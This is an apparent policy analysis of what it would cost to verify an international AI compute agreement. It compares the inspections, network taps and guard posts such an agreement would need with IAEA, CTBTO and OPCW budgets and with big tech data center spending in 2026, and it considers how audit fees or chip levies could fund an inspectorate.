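The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024.

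The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force, so the organization can't yet send inspectors to investigate a suspected test.

### What the IAEA spends on safeguards

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million of this, or 39% of the operating budget. Most of the rest goes to nuclear power, safety, medicine, farming and administration. The draft budget for 2027 is the same size, according to a statement by the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries.

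Beyond the €171.4 million, the agency would like to spend another €51 million on verification work and equipment in 2026, but this depends on voluntary contributions. A small capital allocation brings the total to €223.7 million. Actual spending probably falls between €171.4 million and that total. In 2023 the IAEA spent €161.8 million from its regular budget and €28.4 million from voluntary contributions, according to its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

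The range for 2026 is $186–242 million at the average 2024 exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro. The table divides this range by the workload in the IAEA's *Annual Report 2024*.

| Unit | Number in 2024 | Cost per unit, regular budget only | Cost per unit, including unfunded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities and other locations | 1,388 | $134,000 | $175,000 |
| Verification activities | 3,155 | $59,000 | $77,000 |
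| Days in the field | 14,777 | $12,600 | $16,400 |

A verification activity is usually an inspection, but the agency also counts visits to check a facility's design. The average activity takes 4.7 days in the field, including travel and rest.

The table combines a 2026 budget with a 2024 workload, but the mismatch in years makes little difference. Actual spending and workload for 2023 give $66,000 per activity and $14,400 per day, near the middle of each range. The workload has also been steady. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025.

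The IAEA has 2,562 employees, about 1,000 of whom would work on safeguards if staff were divided among its programs in proportion to the regular budget. Salaries and benefits take up 74% of the operating budget, or about $137,000 per employee. The true average is somewhat higher because voluntary contributions pay for some of the staff, but it is still well below the $240,000 that CBO uses for an American export control official. At $137,000 each, the 2,000 people needed to staff two posts day and night at 200 data centers would cost $274 million a year instead of $480 million. But the IAEA's average includes clerks and assistants, so it is a poor guide to what network engineers would cost.

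### Why a nuclear inspection costs more than $3,000

An IAEA verification activity costs 20 to 26 times as much as the $3,000 visit in the IAPS estimate and about twice as much as the $37,000 visit by a four-person treaty team. If each member of the treaty team spends two days traveling and two on site, the visit takes 16 field days, more than three times the IAEA's average. The IAEA therefore spends five to seven times as much per field day as the treaty team would.

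Fieldwork is a small part of what the IAEA does. At $1,400 a day, the full cost of a BIS employee, 14,777 days of fieldwork would cost about $21 million. The whole agency's travel budget is about $20 million. Even if all of that travel were for safeguards, fieldwork would account for only about a fifth of the $186 million.

The remaining money buys equipment and analysis. At the end of 2024, the agency had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities and received 1,927 data streams remotely from cameras and other instruments. That year it verified about 25,800 seals, collected more than 1,300 samples for its laboratories, and ran 119 training sessions for safeguards staff. Xinhua reports that the agency acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025.

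Analysts in Vienna then compare all this with each state's own reports. The IAEA assesses whole states, not just individual buildings. For 75 states in 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, which required evidence about both declared and undeclared sites.

An AI inspectorate would need to do equivalent work. The next table applies the IAEA's unit costs to data centers, assuming six visits a year to each site and 16 field days per visit.

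| Method | 200 sites | 1,900 sites |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA cost per facility | $27–35 million | $250–330 million |
| IAEA cost per activity | $71–92 million | $670–880 million |
| IAEA cost per field day | $240–320 million | $2.3–3.0 billion |
| Bottom-up, at $37,000 a visit | $44 million | $422 million |

The results differ by a factor of nine or more, depending on which unit one scales up. The cost per facility is probably too low for data centers, since inspectors would visit them more often than most nuclear sites and bring larger teams. The cost per field day is probably too high, because an extra day of reading serial numbers doesn't add another $12,600 of laboratory work in Vienna.

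The cost per activity seems the most reasonable of the three. By that measure, $44 million for visits to 200 sites seems $27–48 million too low. The gap is smaller for the full total of an agreement that only tracks chips, because that total already includes a registry, location checks and 100 analysts.

Even so, treaty teams visiting 200 sites six times a year would use 19,200 field days, about 30% more than the IAEA uses for nuclear inspections worldwide. The inspectorate would need either teams of fewer than four people or more people in the field than the IAEA has.

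The bottom-up totals also mostly omit administration. The IAEA has a separate €94.6 million budget for policy, management and administration. Safeguards make up half of the agency's other operating spending, so their fair share of the administration budget is half, or about $51 million. A new standalone body would have to pay for its own offices and lawyers. Adding overhead in the same proportion as for IAEA safeguards would raise the cost of tracking chips by about $40 million a year.

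### The price of close monitoring in Iran

Average costs are a poor guide to the cost of monitoring a state that others distrust. In 2015, Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA expected monitoring under the deal to cost €9.2 million a year (about $10 million) on top of its ordinary safeguards in the country. By 2019 it had moved €5.2 million of this into its regular budget, and it relied on voluntary contributions for the other €4 million.

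The deal gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz, where instruments continuously measured the enrichment level. The agency also monitored uranium ore and the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so that Iran could not easily supply a secret plant. These checks resemble the factory posts, continuous monitoring and site visits proposed for AI.

The additional monitoring in Iran cost $10 million a year and covered the 18 nuclear facilities and nine other locations Iran had declared, or about $370,000 per location. At that price, monitoring 200 data centers would cost $74 million a year, and monitoring 1,900 would cost $700 million. Two staffed posts at each site would cost more than six times as much, since $10 million would pay for only about eight posts.

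The price was low partly because the IAEA already had most of what it needed. Yukiya Amano, then its director general, said in 2017 that inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran. Dividing the €9.2 million by 3,000 gives about $3,300 a day, roughly a quarter of the agency's average cost per field day. The true cost per additional day was higher, because some of the 3,000 days were for ordinary safeguards. But the agency didn't have to build a laboratory or write accounting software for one more set of checks. A new AI inspectorate would have to pay for its headquarters before it could add a country this cheaply.

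The estimate is also more than ten years old, and wages and prices have risen since. More importantly, it leaves out what Iran spent on preparing declarations, escorting inspectors and providing access, and what other governments spent on gathering intelligence. A treaty on AI compute would have all of these costs too.

### Paying for sensors instead of inspectors

The CTBTO is a better comparison for network taps and location checks, because it spends mainly on equipment and data. Its planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these 337 facilities are complete. The stations measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases in the air.

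States have spent roughly $1 billion building the CTBTO's monitoring system, or about $3 million per facility. The CTBTO's annual budget has been around $130 million in recent years. About four-fifths of that goes to verification, which is about $100 million a year, or $300,000 per facility. This covers station upkeep, the center in Vienna that analyzes the stations' data, and preparations for future inspections, so running the stations alone costs less.

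The bottom-up estimate for edge taps at 200 data centers is $100 million, or $500,000 per site, which is a sixth of the price of a CTBTO facility. Adding taps inside the data centers would bring the total to $10–75 million per site, because a site with 100,000 chips can have 100,000 links to tap, whereas a seismic station has a few instruments.

The bottom-up total includes the cost of replacing the taps every five years but leaves out most of the cost of running them. The CTBTO spends about 10% of the cost of its network every year on operating it and analyzing the data. At the same rate, $2.1–15.1 billion worth of taps would cost $0.2–1.5 billion a year to run. That rate is probably too high for data centers, because they have technicians on site, while some of the CTBTO's stations are on remote islands or in Antarctica.

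The CTBTO's network is affordable because vibrations from a nuclear explosion travel thousands of kilometers through the ground, which lets a few hundred stations cover the planet. A training run produces no comparable signal, so each data center would need its own taps, and the cost would rise with the number of sites.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, resembles an AI inspectorate in that it inspects ordinary companies. Its annual budget is now somewhat over €80 million. Before the pandemic, when the budget was about €70 million, it carried out 241 industry inspections a year. That works out to roughly $300,000 per inspection, but the inspections themselves cost far less, because the budget also paid for other work, including overseeing the destruction of chemical weapons. Nearly 5,000 industrial sites were open to inspection, so inspectors visited about one in twenty each year.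 An AI agreement that required six visits to every site would be much stricter.

### Curl's estimate from 20 organizations

Another way to estimate the cost of verification, besides adding up its parts, is to compare it with the budgets of existing international organizations. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), published by the law and security publication Lawfare, looks at what such organizations cost. It argues that proposals for new AI organizations neglect funding, and suggests how states could pay for one.

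Curl collected the annual budgets of 20 organizations and sorted them by function into six groups. He used the budgets in each group as a guide to what an AI organization with the same function would cost, and discussed how AI might differ.

| Function | Curl's estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
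| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion |

The group relevant to verification is the one that enforces standards, and Curl's main example of it is the IAEA. The top of every range is ten times the bottom, so the estimate gives only an order of magnitude. Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies".

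The budgets for the IAEA's safeguards, the CTBTO and the OPCW all fall between $50 million and $500 million, as does the bottom-up total for an agreement that only tracks chips. This match between the two methods is weak evidence, because the budget of almost any medium-sized international organization would fall in such a wide range. Curl also didn't choose a monitoring threshold or count data centers, and his range excludes equipment that operators would have to buy.

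Curl considers charging companies for audits. About 45 companies had the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. If each paid $200,000 a year, they would contribute $9 million, which he rounds to $10 million. That would cover about 6% of the cost of tracking chips.

Most of the money would have to come from states. Curl recommends compulsory dues large enough to pay for an organization's core work, so that an offended donor can't stop that work by withdrawing a voluntary contribution. The IAEA doesn't fully meet this standard, since 15% of its verification spending in 2023 came from outside the regular budget. Curl also suggests linking dues to what each member gains, as the International Maritime Organization does by charging states according to the size of their merchant fleets.

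An AI inspectorate could similarly charge members in proportion to their compute. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, it would pay about $108 million of a $150 million budget. Curl wants a cap on each member's dues and limits on how much influence those dues buy. Otherwise, the country with the most chips to inspect would also have the most power over the inspectors' budget.

#### Would money be the main obstacle?

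Curl thinks political feasibility would limit a standards-enforcing body more than funding would. Many companies, research groups and governments develop AI models, so enforcing rules on all of them would be difficult. Controlling hardware would be easier because the supply chain is concentrated in a few countries, but this concentration also gives those countries a reason to keep control. He asks why a state that can write export controls with a few allies would let an international body control hardware instead.

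The recent history of the Iran deal supports his view, because a larger inspection budget would not have given the IAEA access to Iran's key nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's annual report, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal in February 2021. In 2023 it withdrew permission for several experienced inspectors to work there, which the IAEA says seriously affected its work at the enrichment plants. The agency has had no access to the key facilities since the war of June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

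However, one possible answer to Curl's question is that export controls let the United States slow China's access to American chips, but don't restrict Chinese-made chips or give China any assurance about American data centers. If each government wanted the other to limit its AI development, it would need a way to check, and would probably have to accept checks in return.

His argument also weakens as the agreement becomes stricter. States that had agreed to inspections would be unlikely to abandon them over $150 million a year, but they might hesitate over $5 billion for inspectors alone, more than ten times the IAEA's entire regular budget.

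### How chips differ from nuclear material

The IAEA's methods are affordable partly because inspectors can measure the physical properties of nuclear material. They can weigh it, count fuel rods, detect radiation and send samples to a laboratory. In 2024 the agency approved a robot for routine inspections that examines spent fuel in cooling ponds by the faint light the fuel gives off. These measurements can confirm what the material is and how much there is. Counting chips doesn't reveal what they compute, so an AI inspectorate would also need taps and recomputation, and the IAEA has no equivalent expense.

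Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable threshold to work with. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, is eight kilograms for plutonium. An AI inspectorate might use 5,000 chips as a similar threshold, but it would have to keep lowering that number as training methods improved.

The IAEA's inspection frequency is a reasonable model for a loose agreement on AI compute but a poor one for a near-halt. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material within about a month, and allows up to a year for material that needs much more processing. Running at half speed, 5,000 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed training limit of 10^24 operations in about five days, so a monthly inspection would come too late. Under a limit of 10^27 operations, the same chips would need about 13 years, and ordinary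 inspections would be frequent enough.

#### Numbers, movement and age

Inspectors would also have to verify more seals than the IAEA does if they sealed every rack of AI chips. At 72 chips per rack, 20 million chips would require about 278,000 seals, 11 times as many as the IAEA verified in 2024. The number could be higher because many racks hold only 32 chips.

Chips are also easy to move. A cluster of 5,000 chips fills about 70 dense racks, or several truckloads. Spent nuclear fuel needs heavy shielded containers and is difficult to move undetected.

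Nuclear work can leave evidence that lasts for years. The IAEA found uranium particles at undeclared locations in Iran, and in 2024 Syria let it take samples at three sites allegedly connected to a building destroyed in 2007, which the agency thinks was very likely a reactor. If a state removed the chips from a secret data center, inspectors would learn little from the empty building about what the chips had computed. An AI inspectorate would have to depend more on witnesses, purchase records and intelligence than the IAEA does.

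The rapid aging of AI chips partly helps inspectors. A stolen batch loses its value within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for far longer than any treaty is likely to last. But rapid replacement also means the chip registry needs frequent updates. Nuclear facilities change slowly, and the IAEA continues to apply safeguards after one closes until it can confirm that nobody could use it again.

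#### Fewer places, but more powerful states

Most AI computing power is in a few places, which is a clear advantage for inspectors. The 200 largest data centers may hold half or more of the world's AI compute, whereas the IAEA covers 1,388 locations. The IAEA also has to review reports from dozens of countries with little or no nuclear material. An AI inspectorate could spend most of its time in the United States and China, which would lower its costs because it would need fewer offices and work in fewer languages and legal systems.

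The IAEA has little experience of fully inspecting the United States or China. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA checks only selected facilities there, under voluntary agreements. Its budget therefore mostly reflects inspections of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China could use much larger resources than those states to deceive inspectors and would have more secrets to protect during a visit, which is a reason to expect an AI inspection to need more people and more secure equipment.

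#### Costs outside the agency's budget

The IAEA also pays for only part of nuclear verification. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements have to run their own systems to account for nuclear material, and operators keep the records and give inspectors access. When a national authority runs its system badly, the IAEA has to spend more time and money.

Twenty-three states and the European Commission also directly support the IAEA's research, equipment and training. The agency shares 411 cameras that belong to national or regional authorities, and its network includes 26 outside laboratories. No single budget includes all these contributions, so the IAEA's accounts don't show the total cost of nuclear verification.

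Operators and governments would pay part of the cost of AI verification too. Comparing the IAEA's budget with a total that includes their share would make AI verification look more expensive, relative to nuclear verification, than it is.

### Comparing the totals

A fairer comparison leaves out the operators' equipment. The bottom-up figures in this table include only staff and visits.

| Organization or agreement | Annual cost |
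|---|---|
| OPCW, entire budget | About $90 million |
| CTBTO, entire budget | About $130 million |
| IAEA safeguards | $186–242 million |
| Curl's range for enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| AI agreement that only tracks chips, 200 sites | $140–160 million |
| AI agreement that limits large training runs, 200 sites | $620–640 million |
| Near-halt to AI development, 1,900 sites | $5.1–6.0 billion |

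Tracking chips would cost a little less than the IAEA's safeguards. That is plausible, since an inspectorate for 200 sites would visit fewer places than the IAEA but count more objects. Adding $40 million for administration would bring the two costs closer.

For the agreement that limits large training runs, nearly all of the gap comes from the guard posts. They cost $480 million and employ 2,000 people, about twice as many as probably work on nuclear safeguards. If cameras and occasional visits could replace them at the price of the additional monitoring in Iran, the replacement would cost $74 million and the total would fall to about $220 million. That is within the IAEA's range, but it depends on whether cameras can detect someone rerouting a cable, which is harder than detecting the removal of a fuel container.

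The same substitution would reduce the cost of a near-halt to about $1.2–2.1 billion, which is still at least five times the IAEA's safeguards spending. The gap in this case is due more to the low monitoring threshold, which greatly increases the number of places to monitor and search.

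## Comparison with spending on AI data centers

The totals that are large compared with the IAEA's budget are still small compared with what companies spend on AI data centers. The largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all published results in October 2026.

### What the largest builders plan to spend

Capital spending is money for things that last several years, such as buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies' capital spending was more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier.

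| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars combined.

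Investors are less enthusiastic. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% the day after its results, and Amazon's fell about 7% in late trading. This could affect Alphabet's spending plans, because its business no longer brings in enough cash to pay for them. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. But neither Alphabet nor Amazon cut its spending forecast for 2026. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity.

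#### How much of it is for AI

None of these totals is purely for AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of Amazon's $78.7 billion in third-quarter spending, although Fitzgerald gives the share as 73%. If AWS gets 65–73% of Amazon's spending for the year, and the other three companies' spending is counted in full, the total for AI and cloud computing is about $640–680 billion.

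Part of this spending pays for buildings. Google spent about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking and 35% on data centers. At Microsoft, about three quarters of capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese report on its results. If equipment makes up 65–75% of spending at all four companies, they would be spending $420–510 billion a year on it, including some for ordinary cloud services.

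Estimates also differ in what they count as spending. A July estimate from the data company FactSet put spending by the largest cloud companies near $800 billion, including finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion for 2026. This total also covers other companies and governments, including those in China. China would account for roughly $100 billion if its share of spending matches the 10% of AI compute that Epoch AI thinks has ended up there since 2022. The China figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because Chinese companies pay different prices for chips and may be spending faster now than in earlier years.

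### Verification as a share of spending

The next table compares annual costs with the four companies' annual spending of about $730 billion. It compares one-time costs with the $1 trillion price of the 20 million AI chips already installed.

| Agreement | Staff and visits per year | Share of annual spending | One-time equipment and space | Share of installed chips' price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | $140–160 million | 0.02% | – | – |
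| Limits on large training runs | $620–640 million | 0.09% | $3–27 billion | 0.3–2.7% |
| Near-halt | $5.1–6.0 billion | 0.7–0.8% | $8–35 billion | 0.8–3.5% |

With one-time costs spread over the useful lives of what they pay for, the total cost of verification ranges from 0.02% of annual spending on AI data centers for the cheapest agreement to 1.6% for the most expensive. Limiting large training runs would cost 0.2–0.8%. These percentages would be 40–70% higher if measured against equipment spending alone, and about a quarter lower if measured against worldwide spending.

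Annual spending is a misleading comparison for an agreement that nearly halted AI development, because most of that spending would stop while the installed chips would still need monitoring. The price of those chips is a better comparison. Staff and visits would cost 0.5–0.6% of that price each year.

### The 1%, 5% and 10% ceilings

In his note on network taps, Cankaya wants verification hardware and its deployment to cost less than 5% as much as the monitored compute, and ideally less than 1%. In his system overview, the ideal is also less than 1%, but the upper limit is 10%.

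Cankaya bases these numbers on his own expectation of what politicians and companies would accept, and cites no survey or earlier regulation for them. He adds that paying huge costs would be sensible if that prevented a catastrophe. Petrie and Aarne's figures for what operators would tolerate, which range from 1% to 20%, are also guesses.

The Carnegie paper offers some outside evidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt site in ten countries over 12 years to show governments how to attract data centers. In the United States, the site would be worth about $10 billion over its life. At $35–60 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $3.5–6 billion to build, so each ceiling can be compared with a loss of similar size in their model.

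| Ceiling | Cost at a 100-megawatt site | Similar loss in the Carnegie model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $35–60 million | Modest tariffs on servers ($43 million) |
| 5% | $175–300 million | Electricity costs 50% higher ($221 million) |
| 10% | $350–600 million | Electricity costs doubled ($441 million) |

A cost of 1% would therefore hardly affect where companies build, but a cost of 10% might. A 10% cost is similar to the loss from a one-year delay, which would move the United States from near the top of the paper's ranking of ten countries to fifth.

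But the ranking matters only if companies can build somewhere else. If all the countries with suitable sites joined an agreement, companies would have nowhere cheaper to go and might accept more than 5%. The ceilings make most sense for a country acting alone or for an agreement with few members.

#### Which designs stay under them

The low estimate of the one-time costs for limiting large training runs is 0.3%, which meets the 1% target. The high estimate is 2.7%, which misses the target but stays under 5%. Adding a secure processor to every chip, installing splitters on the links between groups, and taking all the chips offline for a day could raise the high estimate to 5.7%.

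Cankaya's upper bound in the tap note includes the cost of deployment as well as parts. Taking Colossus 1 offline for a day would cost $52–78 million. Together with labor, this would raise the cost of sampling between groups from 0.2% to 1.0–1.2% of the data center's cost.

Costs at small sites can also be much higher, relative to the price of the chips, than the average suggests. Two posts staffed day and night cost $12 million over five years. If the ceilings also applied to staff, a site would need more than 24,000 chips to keep the cost of those posts under the 1% ceiling, 4,800 for the 5% ceiling, and 2,400 for the 10% ceiling. At a site with 1,000 chips, the posts would cost 24% of the chips' price.

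Cost is only one of Cankaya's requirements. He also wants a system that operators can install within weeks or months, and that doesn't add a significant risk of exposing their data. An operator could reject even a cheap system if it failed to meet one of these requirements.

### When delay costs more than equipment

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that delay reduced a data center's value more than anything else they considered, including taxes, tariffs and power prices.

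| Delay in opening a 100-megawatt US site | Loss | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.95 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $1.93 million |
| 1 year | $543 million | $1.49 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | $1.60 million |

The one-year loss is about 5.5% of the site's value. If the loss were a round 5% and grew evenly over the year, taps costing 1.5% would seem to equal about 110 days of delay, and edge taps costing 0.01% would equal less than one. But the percentages have different bases. The tap estimates are shares of what a data center costs to build, and Carnegie's 5.5% is a share of the larger sum it is worth over its life. The first months of delay also cost more per day than the yearly average. Converting everything to dollars, at $1.95 million a day, gives much shorter delays:

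| Item | Cost at a 100-megawatt site | Delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Edge taps (0.01%) | $0.35–0.6 million | 4–7 hours |
| Two posts staffed day and night, for one year | $2.4 million | 30 hours |
| Sampling between groups (0.2%) | $7–12 million | 4–6 days |
| Deeper taps (1.5%) | $53–90 million | 27–46 days |

If a finished data center had to wait three months for optical switches, the scarcest part of the sampling taps, the delay would cost the operator 15–25 times as much as the taps. Letting the site open with edge taps and adding the rest later would be cheaper, if the verifier could accept weaker evidence in the meantime.

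The same is true of inspectors. If a site can't open until a team has counted its chips, a shortage of teams would quickly cost more than hiring more of them. For example, if companies opened 10 gigawatts of new capacity a year and each site waited a month, they would lose about $6 billion, roughly the high estimate for the whole agreement on large training runs. At $35–60 billion per gigawatt, the four companies' spending on AI and cloud computing in 2026 would pay for more than 10 gigawatts.

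Stopping a working data center for a day costs more than opening it a day late, because the day's income is lost for good, while a late opening only postpones much of it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $6.5 million a day. At that rate, one or two days offline would cost as much as the sampling taps.

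The paper behind these figures calls its conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private, and it puts more confidence in the trends than in any single number. It covers ten countries, but not China. It also argues that a developer who gets its chips late falls behind its rivals, though this would matter less if an agreement delayed everyone equally. Delay is mainly a problem for loose agreements that let the industry keep growing, since a strict agreement would allow few new data centers.

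### Does a tiny share mean that verification is affordable?

The checks would cost $620–640 million, which is 0.09% of what four companies spend but more than the IAEA's entire regular budget. Governments would have to find this money among their other expenses, so the small percentage doesn't show that they could easily afford the checks.

Even for the companies, spending is a poor guide to how much money they have left. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash remaining after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. These four and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. If these five companies paid for the same share of the equipment to monitor large training runs, they would pay $2–19 billion, or 3–31% of the four companies' free cash flow.

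Even $27 billion is less than 4% of the companies' capital spending for the year, so an agreement that slightly slowed their chip purchases would free enough money to pay for all the equipment. The industry as a whole could therefore afford it, though smaller owners without much cash might struggle.

Having the money also doesn't make trained people available immediately. Microsoft added 24 data centers in the third quarter, according to 陆. If each were large enough to need two posts staffed day and night, the posts would cost $58 million a year, or 0.03% of Microsoft's capital spending. They would need 240 employees, more than twice the number of inspectors at the OPCW. Many of the 24 may be ordinary cloud data centers that an agreement wouldn't cover, but the count includes only one of the four companies.

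A low price also doesn't show that the checks work. Tracking chips, for example, costs 0.02% of annual spending but can't reveal a forbidden training run at a declared site. A state deciding whether to join would care more about its chance of catching a violation and how much harm a missed one could do. The cheaper version of a check would be a waste of money if a rival government could defeat it and spending an extra 1% would have prevented that.

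### Audit fees and levies

States could pass some of the inspectorate's costs on to operators. Curl's audit fees of roughly $200,000 per company would raise about $10 million a year, but only if member states made the audits compulsory by law. He bases the fee on a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that AI audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He points out that US public companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial reporting law.

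That fee would pay for only five treaty-team visits at $37,000 each. That might be enough for a company with one data center but not for one with dozens. The next table shows what operators would pay if fees covered all the staff and visits.

| Agreement | Annual staff and visits | Share covered by $10 million | Average for each of 45 companies | Levy per installed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | $150 million | 7% | $3.3 million | $7.50 |
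| Limits on large training runs | $630 million | 1.6% | $14 million | $31.50 |
| Near-halt | $5.5 billion | 0.2% | $122 million | $275 |

Fees rarely cover an international organization's whole budget. Curl cites the International Organization for Standardization, which got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of its standards, and the International Telecommunication Union, which recovered 20.9% of its 2024 budget through charges such as filing fees. If an AI inspectorate raised a third of a $150 million budget from 45 companies, each would pay about $1.1 million, half of what an average public company spends on complying with Sarbanes-Oxley.

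A compulsory levy on chips or sites could raise more. The highest annual rate in the table is only 0.55% of the price of a $50,000 chip. A levy would give owners some reason to leave old chips out of the registry, but a weak one compared with the reasons a state might have for hiding them.

Charging per chip would make large operators subsidize small ones. At $31.50 per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would pay $3.2 million a year, more than the $2.6 million that its posts and visits cost. A site with 5,000 chips would need about the same number of inspectors but pay only $158,000. A flat charge per site would avoid this and encourage operators to move chips into fewer buildings, which would make the whole system cheaper. But $2.6 million a year would be a heavy charge for a small site, and a university would probably have to give up its chips.

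Governments could instead tax new chips. At 10 million chips a year, a tax of $63 each would raise $630 million. The tax would be easy to collect because few companies make AI chips, but the income would shrink or disappear if the agreement restricted production. Charging for installed chips would bring in steadier income, but it would give the inspectorate a financial interest in letting the number of chips grow, unless states fixed its budget separately.

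A levy would still depend on states, because national governments would probably collect it and could withhold it in a dispute. Where the state owns the data center, as with military sites, the levy would only move money from one public account to another.

Operators might accept a levy more readily if it paid for faster inspections, since funding two posts for a year costs about as much as 30 hours of delay. The inspectorate would still have to assign the inspectors itself, because inspectors whom operators chose or paid directly would have a reason to approve sites quickly and overlook problems.
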